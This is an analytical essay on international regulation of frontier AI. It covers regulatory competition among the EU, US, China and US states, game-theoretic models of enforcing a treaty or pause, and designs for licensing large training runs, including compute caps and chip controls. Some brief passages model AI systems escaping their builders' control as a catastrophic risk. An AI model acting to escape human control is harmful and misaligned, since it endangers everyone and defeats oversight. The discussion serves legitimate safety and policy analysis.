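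One stated aim of the change was to make the EU more competitive. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025 as part of a package meant to do this by cutting administrative burdens by at least 25% for all businesses by 2029, according to Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. When negotiators reached a deal in May, a representative of the Council presidency said it would strengthen the EU's "overall competitiveness", according to CoinGeek's *EU lawmakers agree provisional deal on simplified AI rules*.

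Officials also had a practical reason for the delay, since the technical standards that would show companies how to comply weren't ready. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* describes the delay as giving the industry time to put the standards in place. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) also criticizes the lack of standards and guidance, although this industry association had wanted simpler rules since early 2025.

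The Commission first proposed to link the dates to the availability of standards and other support, and to delay them by at most 16 months, according to SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025). The final law set fixed dates instead, so companies keep the extra time even if the standards are ready early.

None of this shows that the EU was trying to keep AI developers from leaving or to match looser rules elsewhere. The Commission has proposed ten such simplification packages since February 2025, on subjects including agriculture and chemicals, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release on the website of the EU's diplomatic service. Late standards might have forced a delay even without foreign competition. The same law also added bans on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or depictions of child sexual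 abuse, and a government trying mainly to please AI companies would have had little reason to add them.

### The American argument about China

President Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 is a more direct example because it ended a compute-based rule. According to Abiri, the White House called the order's requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. Trump then ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

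Competition was therefore an official reason for abolishing the rule. It may not have been the decisive one, since Trump revoked dozens of Biden's other orders the same day, many of them unrelated to technology.

Members of Congress have used the same argument against rules that don't exist yet. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." That May, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race, but Congress didn't enact it.

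Companies also used the argument about competition with China. OpenAI told the government in March 2025 that state rules could weaken the economy and national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Both companies would have benefited from fewer rules whether or not China was a threat. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. In a 2026 essay he supported a slower pace that included global cooperation, which suggests that he, at least, had objected to the United States slowing down alone.

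Whether a treaty would change American policy depends on how many opponents of regulation would accept strict limits at home if adversaries made comparable commitments. Abiri describes reluctance of this kind, which a treaty that bound China could overcome. But he also reports that Trump threatened to withdraw from international AI agreements and pressed allies to loosen their own rules. A government that worried only about being undercut would welcome strict rules in other countries. Pressing allies to deregulate makes more sense as a way to protect American companies' sales abroad, and a treaty would not remove that motive.

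### Whether the race is a mistake

Abiri calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He thinks this belief is wrong even for a government that cares only about national security. If each country deregulates to get ahead, all of them become more vulnerable, a result he calls "mutually assured deregulation".

His first argument is that a lead in AI doesn't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, he writes, so a country that permanently weakens its rules may gain only a few months. The warning is sensible, but a narrow gap can also make governments more afraid of losing, like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

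Abiri also argues that good regulation often helps innovation by reducing uncertainty. He relies on research about environmental rules, including a review that found they generally had small effects on competitiveness. Those findings are a doubtful guide to the effects of a licence that could delay a frontier model for months. His claim that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD" overstates the role of regulation.

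His last argument is that deregulation makes a country less secure, because dangerous capabilities spread to its enemies and to terrorists. He expects more cyberattacks and disinformation at first, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AI systems that nobody can control. This is his strongest argument, because being first would not protect a country from any of these threats.

If Abiri is right on every point, each country would benefit from regulating even if the others didn't. Governments would then need better advice more than a treaty. But his security argument is only partly about each country's own choices. Neither American nor Chinese rules can stop a company in the other country from building a dangerous model. Common rules would still help with dangers that cross borders in a way that better national policy could not.

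### China's rules and the American state laws

China regulated generative AI in 2023 without waiting for a treaty. Its rules require companies that offer such products to the public to file their algorithms with the authorities and undergo security assessments. Their systems must also respect "core socialist values". The final version was weaker than the draft, as the government dropped a blanket requirement to obtain a licence in advance and an unrealistic demand for accuracy.

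Competition is a plausible explanation. Abiri cites the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Reuters saw the change as a sign that Beijing wanted to support the industry. Neither is direct evidence of why officials changed the draft, and Abiri acknowledges that the evidence is more circumstantial than in the United States because China's internal debates are secret. The government may instead have wanted more growth at home.

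China kept its rules on what chatbots tell Chinese users. Those rules serve the government's own interests, so it has reason to keep them whatever other countries do. It has much less to gain from rules that mainly protect foreigners from a catastrophe. The Chinese case therefore shows that governments will regulate AI during a race, but not that they will adopt the rules a treaty would require.

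California, New York and Illinois also passed their laws without a treaty. California had the most to lose because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based there. New York and Illinois copied much of its law and made parts of it stricter. If competition were as strong as the theory's supporters fear, at least one of these states should have tried to attract developers by not passing a law.

Yet their behaviour doesn't rule out regulatory chill. By the logic of Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi's test, states that act after a competitor may have been waiting for it to act. But New York and Illinois may instead have found it easier to adapt an existing law than to write a new one, and the order of events fits both explanations.

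These laws also cost a large developer little to comply with, and one that moved its offices to Texas would still have to follow the rules of the states where it offers its models. Two of the conditions for a race to the bottom were therefore largely missing. A national licence for training, by contrast, could delay a company's most important product by months, and the company could avoid it by training in another country unless the licence also applied to models trained abroad. The survival of the state laws is therefore weak evidence that such a licence would survive without an agreement between countries.

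## How a common rule changes what each state gains from undercutting

A treaty on training licences would stop governments from undercutting one another's safety rules only if they expected to do better by keeping the common rule than by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how good the monitoring and how large the penalties would have to be. In a simple case, moderate monitoring and penalties are enough, but the levels needed rise quickly with the value of winning the race. They would fall if governments thought that racing was likely to ruin them too.

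Even full compliance would not guarantee safety, because the parties might agree on a rule that is too weak or that leaves companies free to race in other ways.

### Two states choosing between strict and lax rules

Suppose two states each choose strict or lax rules for the largest training runs. Each state gets an invented score that combines the safety, business and power it ends up with.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
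|---|---|---|
| A is strict | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| A is lax | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B is strict, A gets 8 with lax rules and 6 with strict ones. If B is lax, A gets 3 with lax rules and 1 with strict ones. A therefore does better with lax rules whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both choose lax rules and get 3 each, although each would get 6 if both were strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises alone don't solve it because each state gains by breaking its promise.

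Under a treaty, inspectors detect a lax state with probability p, and a detected state suffers a penalty, F. A state with a strict partner then gets 8 − pF on average if it undercuts and 6 if it stays strict, so staying strict is better when pF is greater than 2. That requires F to be above 4 if inspectors detect half of all violations, and above 10 if they detect one in five.

In this example, lax rules are also worth 2 more than strict ones when the other state is lax. A large enough penalty makes strict rules the better choice whatever the other state does, so neither state has to trust the other. This is the best case for a treaty, but someone must impose the penalty even on a powerful state.

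The only penalty might be that the other state abandons its own rules. A state caught cheating before it gained anything would then get 3 instead of 8, a loss of 5. Keeping strict rules would be the better choice if the chance of early detection were above 40%. In practice, the chance of detection, p, depends on how well inspectors can track chips and training runs, and the penalty, F, depends on what the other parties can withhold.

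### When the game repeats

Governments deal with each other for years, so a state that cheats now can lose cooperation later. Suppose the two states play the same game in every period, with no outside penalty. Each stays strict until it sees the other be lax, then stays lax forever. A cheater gets 8 in the first period and 3 in every later one, instead of 6 throughout.

Whether a government gains from cheating depends on the discount factor, d, which is the value today of one point in the next period. Staying strict is worth 6/(1 − d) in total, and cheating is worth 8 + 3d/(1 − d). Staying strict is at least as good as cheating if d is 0.4 or more, so even fairly short-sighted governments could cooperate.

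Slow detection makes this harder. If the other state notices only after three periods, the cheater gets 8 points in each of them, and d must be at least about 0.74. For any delay, a point received when the cheating is detected must be worth at least 0.4 points today. Most governments would hardly care about a delay of three months but might care about one of three years.

The discount factor also has to allow for the chance that the game ends. A government may expect to lose the next election, or one state may win the AI race so completely that the other can no longer punish it. If a government saw a 30% chance of such an ending each year, its discount factor could be at most 0.7, and a three-year delay in detection would be too long.

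If the two states face this choice repeatedly, both could in principle stay strict without a treaty. But they could also both stay lax indefinitely, since neither gains by becoming strict alone. A treaty could help them move to the better outcome by defining what counts as a violation and making violations easier to see.

### Why a larger prize needs stronger enforcement

The payoff of 8 for being the only state to undercut may be far too low for AI. The next table raises it and keeps the other payoffs the same.

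| Payoff for undercutting alone | Penalty must exceed, if p = 0.5 | Penalty must exceed, if p = 0.2 | Lowest d, detection after one period | Lowest d, detection after three periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| 12 | 12 | 30 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 28 | 70 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

When the payoff from cheating rises from 8 to 12, the gain over complying rises from 2 to 6, so the penalty has to triple. A penalty that would deter a state from undercutting the rule to attract a few companies might not deter it from doing so to seek military dominance.

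*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adapts Armstrong and colleagues' model of competing developers to two states, and adds luck, so the better performer doesn't always win. A number called decisiveness sets how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 62% of the time if decisiveness is 5, and more than 99% of the time if it is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety can win the race.

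Decisiveness also affects whether sharing information improves safety. States compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of both states' capabilities is safer than each state knowing only its own, except when decisiveness is high. Records of who holds which chips could therefore reduce competition in an ordinary rivalry but intensify it in one where a few weeks' lead seemed to matter.

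### When assurance is enough

In a prisoner's dilemma, a state gains by undercutting a strict rival. But an unsafe AI could harm the state that built it. Suppose this danger lowers the payoff for undercutting alone from 8 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same. Each state now prefers strict rules if the other is strict, since it gets 6 instead of 5. It still prefers lax rules if the other is lax, since it gets 3 instead of 1.

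This is an assurance game, in which each state will be strict without the threat of a penalty if it is fairly confident that the other will be strict too. If q is the probability that the other state will be strict, a strict state gets 6q + (1 − q) on average and a lax state gets 5q + 3(1 − q), so strictness is better when q is above two thirds. Inspections would then be useful mainly for reassuring honest governments, and even imperfect inspections might be enough.

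If the danger also lowered the payoff from 3 to below 1 when both states are lax, each state would choose strict rules whatever the other did, and a treaty would have no race to stop.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses this reasoning to argue that a ban on developing superintelligence could be in each state's own interest. The paper defines superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human thinking in virtually every economically relevant field. In its model, two states choose once whether to race or pause. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both. A state that paused can still win later, and its win is safe. A safe win is worth 1, losing to a safe winner is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe is worth −C.

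If two states are equally capable and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to succeed, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. According to Roussel and colleagues' formulas, it will race against a pausing rival if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in an assurance game, in which both will pause if they trust each other. Above 8.9, each does better to pause even if the other races. If the loser received 30% of the winner's benefit, these limits would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

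A gap between the states changes which one has a reason to break a mutual pause. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both paused. It then has no reason to break the pause, however small C is. The other state could raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing alone, and would do so unless C were at least about 3.6. Enforcement would have to concentrate on the state that was behind. But *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of such races, suggests that a lagging state is less of a threat if the two are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. In those cases, it uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

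Roussel and colleagues' argument is weakest on C, because the cost that matters is the one governments believe in. The researchers take polls, expert statements and the new AI safety institutes as signs that perceived danger is rising. They also cite President Biden's executive order, which is no longer in force. Public concern may be growing without changing what governments do.

The model also treats a pause as completely safe, which favours pausing. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. These points do not make the mathematics wrong, but the argument is about superintelligence, and a licensing treaty would also cover models that governments would probably see as less dangerous to themselves. With those models,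 governments would be closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

### How long two rivals could keep a pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma and asks how long two countries could keep an agreement to stop advancing AI. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances and the other doesn't respond in time, the one that advances gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6.

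The agreement has no fines. If one country discovers the other's cheating in time, it starts racing again and the cheater's payoff falls to 1.0. Undetected cheating yields 0.7 more than compliance, and timely detection lowers the cheater's payoff by 2.2, so a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating. That is a low requirement, but at that rate a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

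The requirement becomes harder to meet as the pause goes on. In the model, compute keeps doubling every six months even while research on more capable AI stands still. A lagging country that began cheating on the first day would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. It would need 8.6 months if it began after a year, and 5.7 months if it began after two. Inspectors have less and less time to detect cheating, so the countries must pay for more intensive monitoring.

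After 18.9 months, this monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the cost would let them cooperate for 31.8 months, while doubling it would prevent them from starting. Rivals that are more alike have less time to cooperate. If the country that was behind had as much compute as the leader and did all its own research, it could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the original cost of monitoring.

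Danger can also make cheating harder to deter. Gan's main example assumes a 20% risk of catastrophe if one country races and 40% if both do. He also tries the much higher risk from his simulated scenario, in which a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At that risk, a country that discovered cheating would rather wait than join the race. Its rival would know this, so the threat to restart would not deter cheating until about six months of safety research had made a race less dangerous. High danger can therefore leave a cautious state unable to respond to a reckless one in Gan's model, whereas enough danger makes every state pause in Roussel and colleagues' model.

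Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and acknowledges that he had no evidence to guide some of the values behind them, so 18.9 months is not a prediction. He also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive in itself. In his simulation, a cheater that overtook the leader would still reach the most advanced stage of AI second, because the leader would restart and pass it. The cheater would therefore gain nothing if only finishing first mattered.

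The benefit of a pause is equally uncertain. In Gan's simulation, a mutual 24-month pause reduces the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country succeeds. If the other country must still complete its own dangerous development, the probability is 79%. In that case, a treaty would also have to govern what happens after the pause.

### What governments' past behaviour suggests

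Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, compare forms of governance instead of building a formal model. They argue that shared norms and professional standards may be enough if countries mainly need to coordinate, but that countries in a prisoner's dilemma need explicit rewards and punishments. They expect competition for military and economic power to make a prisoner's dilemma more likely for AI.

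They find no clear example of major powers agreeing to restrict the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention isn't a clear example because the nuclear powers already had a more useful weapon. The convention also included no means of verification, and the Soviet Union flagrantly violated it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences that didn't work well at the time, and the United States withdrew when they began to look viable.

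This record is a reason not to assume that assurance will be enough, but it doesn't settle what governments would do about AI. In most of these cases the danger came from an enemy using the weapon, whereas an AI could escape the control of the country that built it. Governments that believed in that danger would have a reason for restraint that was much weaker with missiles. Companies also do most frontier AI development, and Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that governments can regulate and fine companies in ways they can't regulate or fine each other.

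### How a treaty could fail even if every state complied

So far, a strict rule has meant one that every state benefits from keeping. But governments would first have to negotiate that rule, and any of them could refuse to join. Suppose state A wants to require licences for the 30 largest training runs each year. State B would prefer to cover five, and would rather have no treaty than cover more than ten. A treaty that includes B can therefore cover at most ten.

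The least willing state limits what the treaty can achieve, a problem critics call the lowest common denominator. The phrase is slightly too pessimistic, because B may accept more than the five it would have chosen, and A can offer it something in return. Gan finds the same with monitoring, where the country that gains least from the agreement determines the most that both will pay. If the stronger country could expect 55% of the control at stake in a race instead of half, the weaker one would have less reason to cooperate, and the agreement would last 10.8 months instead of 18.9.

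Early negotiations may produce a stronger rule. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a state which doesn't know whether it would win a race will prefer rules that limit the race and protect the losers. As it becomes more confident of winning, it may want weaker rules. The United States and China both have some reason to think they could win, so a strict treaty between them may be harder to reach.

As Revesz warned, competition could also move to whatever the rule leaves out. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) assumes that AI would keep improving under a limit on training compute because developers would find better data and algorithms. National rules sometimes exempt work for the government's own security agencies, and a similar exemption in a treaty would leave out some of the most worrying projects. If a treaty required safety audits but didn't limit the speed of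 development, competition could move to speed.

In the two-state game, suppose competition outside the rule cuts the payoff for mutual strictness from 6 to 4.5. Each state still does better than the 3 it gets without the treaty. But if undercutting still yields 8, the gain from cheating rises from 2 to 3.5, and the penalty must be above 7 instead of 4 when p is 0.5. A rule with large gaps is therefore less useful to the states that comply and harder to enforce.

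### When a weak rule lowers safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a weak rule can make a product less safe than no rule at all. In the paper's model, a developer builds a general AI model and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use. The two companies share the revenue, and both can spend money on safety.

A simple version of the model shows the effect. Suppose each point of safety in the final product earns the developer and the specialist 1 each, and adding n points costs a company n²/2. Without regulation, each company adds one point, since a second would cost more than it earned, and the product has a safety of 2.

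Suppose a regulator now requires a safety level of 1.8 from the specialist alone. The developer can leave all the safety work to the specialist, which raises the developer's profit from 1.5 to 1.8. The specialist's profit falls from 1.5 to 0.18, but it still does better than if it gave up the product. Final safety falls from 2 to 1.8, even though both companies obey the law.

A minimum for the developer prevents this. If the regulator also required the developer to add at least 1.2 points, the specialist would again add one point of its own, for a total of 2.2. Their combined profit would rise from 3 to about 3.2. Laufer and colleagues find that well-chosen minimums for both companies can leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

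A treaty on training licences would avoid the arrangement that causes the problem here because it would bind the developer, but a treaty that only checked finished products might not. A similar problem could arise between regulators if national authorities tested less because they expected an international body to catch what they missed. This is only an analogy, since the model has a single regulator and no competing states.

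A uniform rule could lower safety more directly by replacing stricter national ones. Suppose two states have safety standards of 8 and 2, and a treaty sets both at 4. The average falls from 5 to 4. Whether that makes the world less safe depends on where the danger comes from. If a catastrophe is most likely to begin in the laxer state, raising its standard from 2 to 4 could be worth lowering the other state's from 8 to 4.

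### Minimum standards and later tightening

States can avoid that loss by making the treaty's standard a minimum and letting any party go further. In the last example, the standards would become 8 and 4, for an average of 6. The stricter state would still face some competition, but the gap between it and its rival would shrink from 6 to 4, and it could not weaken its rules below 4. The stricter parts of the New York and Illinois laws suggest that some governments will go beyond a common standard when the extra cost is small.

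A minimum also lets states regulate whatever the treaty omits, but it doesn't require them to, and the pressure to compete on those matters would remain. A minimum is therefore a good safeguard against a treaty weakening the rules in strict states, but only a partial one against companies racing in other ways.

The parties could start with a weak standard and tighten it later. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how a few countries with similar aims could adopt national standards, gradually align them, and use them as "stepping stones" to a broader agreement. Finke suggests changing a compute limit in stages, with a new organization working out the conditions during a fixed first period. He focuses on when to loosen the limit, but governments could use the same procedure to tighten it.

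The least willing state would have to agree again each time the rule was tightened, unless the original treaty let a majority or an expert body decide. Such a provision would make tightening easier but joining less attractive. Finke expects governments to value a way to leave the agreement, because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly.

In Gan's model, the time available to catch a cheater shrinks as compute grows, which is another reason not to rely on slow improvement. A treaty that began with weak monitoring might become unworkable before the parties strengthened it. Some stricter terms would also make an agreement easier to keep. If both countries had to do the same amount of safety research during the pause, cooperation would be safer and therefore worth more to them. In Gan's example, cooperation would then last 25.5 months instead of 18.9, and that gain would remain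 unless the extra inspections raised the cost of monitoring by more than about 27%. Governments that can't yet agree on a strict compute threshold might therefore do better to start with strong monitoring and shared safety duties, and tighten the threshold later.

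## Who would issue licences: national regulators, certified regulators or an international agency

Most proposals for international licensing follow one of three designs. In the first, national regulators issue the licences and an international body checks the regulators. In the second, a network of national safety institutes oversees audits of the largest training runs and can pause dangerous ones. In the third, a treaty forbids runs above a compute threshold, and some versions put inspectors in the data centres.

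Giving an international body more control makes it harder for governments to be lenient with their own companies, but it also requires governments to give up more independence and disclose more secrets. Governments would probably find it easiest to accept a system in which the international body certifies national regulators. However, the leading proposal for such a system exempts military and intelligence projects, where the temptation to cut corners on safety may be greatest.

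Suppose an American company plans the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP training run calculated earlier, which would take ten thousand H100s about 104 days. The table shows what would happen to the run under each design.

| | Certified regulators | Audits with a power to pause | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the plan | The American regulator | Auditors and the safety institutes | The American government and, in some drafts, an international body |
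| Who decides | The American regulator | The network of institutes, if it finds the risk unacceptable | Nobody, because the run is illegal |
| Who inspects | The American regulator, which an international body audits | Auditors, under the network's supervision | National officials or international inspectors |
| Who can stop the run | The American regulator | The network | The American government and, in some drafts, other parties |

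### Certifying national regulators

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To get a certificate, a country would have to put common standards into law and show that it could enforce them.

Those standards could include three licences. A developer would need one for each model above a compute threshold, which Trager and colleagues suggest setting at 10^24 FLOP. Companies that train on a large scale would need a second, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a third. The overlap makes evasion harder. A company that split a training run among twelve data centres of 900 chips each would avoid the data-centre licence but still need the other two.

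Before training, the American company would tell its national regulator which data, methods and hardware it planned to use. The company or an outside evaluator would assess the risks, and the regulator would decide whether to grant a licence. Officials could also check that the run took place on the declared hardware. The international body would see none of this unless the government asked for help monitoring companies. That service is meant to make joining cheap for developing countries.

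A country with lax rules would lose trade, because certified states would refuse imports that contain AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to sell those states chips. In the earlier hypothetical, a country rejected a licence because $4 billion of business would have moved to a country without one. Suppose customers in certified states account for three quarters of that business, and companies that move can no longer sell to them. Only $1 billion would then leave, and the licence would bring the country a net gain of $1 billion instead of a loss of $2 billion. In this example, the licence is worthwhile only if certified states account for more than half of the business.

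That calculation holds only if officials can tell where a model was trained and keep it out. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods.

Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually hurts the countries that impose the punishment too, so each hopes that another will act. To address this, Trager and colleagues propose that a country should get a certificate only if it has already written restrictions on trade with violators into its own law. These would then apply unless governments changed the law. But if one of the largest markets left, others might follow, and the arrangement could collapse.

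Certification works best against governments that attract companies by requiring no licence, and less well against those that grant licences too easily. If one certified regulator took six weeks over a decision and another took six months, companies would have a reason to prefer the first. An auditor who read only the two countries' laws would miss the difference. Examining individual decisions might reveal it, but probably after a 104-day training run had finished.

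It also does little about models that never cross a border. A company or government that used a model only internally would have no exports to lose, although it might still need foreign chips.

### A standards body without a treaty

In a December essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Trager (2026) recommends a similar organization that governments could set up within months. He sees little hope at present that the United States and China will agree to a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. Instead, a summit or ministerial declaration could establish the body, as a G7 declaration in 1989 established the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

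His examples of standards concern dangerous abilities and practices more than compute. They include a ban on models that pose serious biological risks, compulsory safety evaluations by outsiders, and strict supervision of AI systems that develop their own successors. Member states could refuse to trade with countries that did not meet the standards. The Netherlands, for example, could withhold the machines that print the most advanced chips.

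Trager argues that compliance would be easy to check because laws are public. The international body could read American laws and executive orders to find out whether the United States required companies to report incidents, without sending anyone to California. That would show whether a government had adopted a rule, but not whether it applied the rule to its most valuable companies. He would partly fill this gap with data from companies that rent out computing power and information that leading developers agreed to share.

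If this worked, governments could, without a treaty, remove much of the gain from undercutting safety rules. But they could leave without breaking any legal obligation, so the arrangement would last only as long as they valued the trade.

An opinion article in Fortune (2026) also argues that finance is a better model than nuclear arms control, because state programmes with identifiable facilities built nuclear weapons, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure around the world. The contrast is weaker for the largest training runs, because they need data centres that are hard to hide.

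PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) describes a version proposed by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that wouldn't depend on either superpower. EU members and countries such as India, Japan and Brazil would open their combined markets only to companies that accepted independent audits and pre-release testing. An American developer could then qualify even if its own government had no licensing system.

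Such a route matters because the United States doesn't yet have a regulator that could earn a certificate. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed requiring outside testing of every model above a compute threshold, with legal power to block releases, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*. This would come close to a licence to release a model rather than to train one, so the company in the example could finish its training run and use the model internally before anyone had authority to stop it.

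The American government can stop a model without a licensing law. According to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, the government used export controls in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, and Anthropic had to disable the model. But this power doesn't reassure other countries, because nothing obliges the government to use it against a company it wants to help.

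### Audits with a power to pause

Scholefield and colleagues would give their network of national safety institutes more control over individual training runs. For runs above a compute threshold, their treaty would require audits of the model and of the developer's information security and risk management.

The network's effect would depend greatly on who could order a pause. If only the American institute could stop an American company, the others could only advise, and the system would resemble national licensing. If a majority of institutes could do it, foreign governments could overrule the US government, which would probably demand a veto. If any single institute could do it, a government might stop a rival's training run for commercial reasons.

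Information security audits are important because anyone who stole the finished model would get the benefit of a very expensive training run without passing an audit.

The results of model tests are harder to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues report Luca Righetti's point that failing a test for a dangerous ability is more informative than passing it. A model that can't answer questions about biology probably can't help an amateur make a biological weapon, but one that can answer them may not be able to help either. He thinks a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make such a weapon would be more convincing.

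A trial like that would take time, so the treaty needs a rule for what happens in the meantime. If the institutes must first show that the risk is unacceptable, the company can keep training until they have the evidence. If the company must show that its model is safe, as Miotti and Wasil want, it has a reason to help the testers finish quickly.

Testers would also need a legal right to examine models. American companies grant access at their discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and for one release at a time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The article warns that a certificate based on a single assessment is unreliable for a system that keeps changing. A treaty of this kind would therefore need to require repeated audits during training and after release.

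International oversight of audits would make it harder for a government to quietly approve a dangerous training run, because foreign institutes would know about the evidence. But it wouldn't stop companies from racing as fast as the audits allowed. Gan's objection to safety requirements applies here, because a company can meet them and still put more compute into making its models more capable.

The network would also have to grow. In early 2025, Scholefield and colleagues listed safety institutes or similar bodies in the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, but not in China. If China stayed out, the network could pause an American training run while a Chinese competitor continued its own.

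### Forbidding the largest runs

A compute cap avoids the argument over test results, because a run above the threshold is illegal regardless of the results. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted a treaty with a cap of 10^24 FLOP, so the run in the example would be 36 times the limit. The treaty would also ban human-level AI, even if it took little compute, and would cover both military and civilian projects.

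This treaty is strict, but it would at first rely on national governments. They would report the locations of large concentrations of advanced hardware, though the draft doesn't say how large, and promise to negotiate the creation of an international agency. They would report suspected work on highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto action against themselves.

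Each government would also have to test an emergency plan for stopping an illegal run before, or immediately after, it crossed the cap. The plan would need to work quickly, because ten thousand H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than three days.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose giving an international coalition much more control. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Their agreement has the same cap of 10^24 FLOP, and the coalition would have to approve and monitor any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

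Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed earlier, they could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10^24. A small group that hid its chips could therefore do some unapproved training but would struggle to exceed the cap.

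The American company could keep its data centre and use it to run existing models for customers. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips, at least until engineers developed reliable ways to check their use remotely.

With only a cap in place, the company could still learn a great deal. It could use the compute for its forbidden run to do 36 runs, each just under 10^24 FLOP, and find better training methods. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring approval for such runs and restricting research that would advance AI towards superintelligence. Their agreement would be harder to evade than a simple cap, but governments would have to police what scientists study.

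Other proposals would build the limits into the chips. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe a "Compute Pause Button" made up of hardware limits, records of chips and their buyers, export controls and production quotas. They compare such preventive measures to withholding tax from wages instead of collecting it later. For example, if chips stopped working without a regularly renewed licence, an authority could end a company's training run by refusing to renew the licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of these mechanisms, particularly those that require changes to hardware, are not ready for use.

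Several proposals combine controls of this kind with licensing. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, four of which require an authority's approval before training. Two of those four, one by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the other by Miotti and colleagues, also license developers or users. Aguirre's is the only one of the eight without on-site inspectors.

Under a cap, no party to the treaty may license a training run above the limit, so no member government can offer a lax licence for one. Countries outside the treaty still could. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the rule elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

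### An exception for a joint laboratory

Some proposals would let one international laboratory train models that nobody else may build. In a policy paper separate from the treaty, Miotti and Wasil suggested this for models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Tolga Bilge's draft, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, would reserve models above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory, which would also research AI safety.

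The main advantage of an international monopoly is that other countries could share in the research without competing. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) add that it would require less invasive monitoring than other forms of control, though it might erode national sovereignty.

If a model is too dangerous for a company because nobody knows how to control it, an international laboratory wouldn't know how to control it either. Supporters of such a laboratory can reply that it would have no rival, so it could wait until it knew how. Without a rival, it would not face the pressure in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where developers take risks because someone else might win. But the laboratory could still make a mistake, or a government could seize its work.

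### Why the proposed thresholds differ so much

The table compares the thresholds in five proposals. The figures for Bilge and for PauseAI, a campaign group, come from Scholefield and colleagues' review.

| Proposal | Licence or supervision above | Joint laboratory only above | Forbidden above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^21 FLOP | – | 10^24 FLOP |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | – | 10^24 FLOP |
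| Bilge | – | 10^23 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | – | – |
| PauseAI | 10^25 FLOP | – | – |

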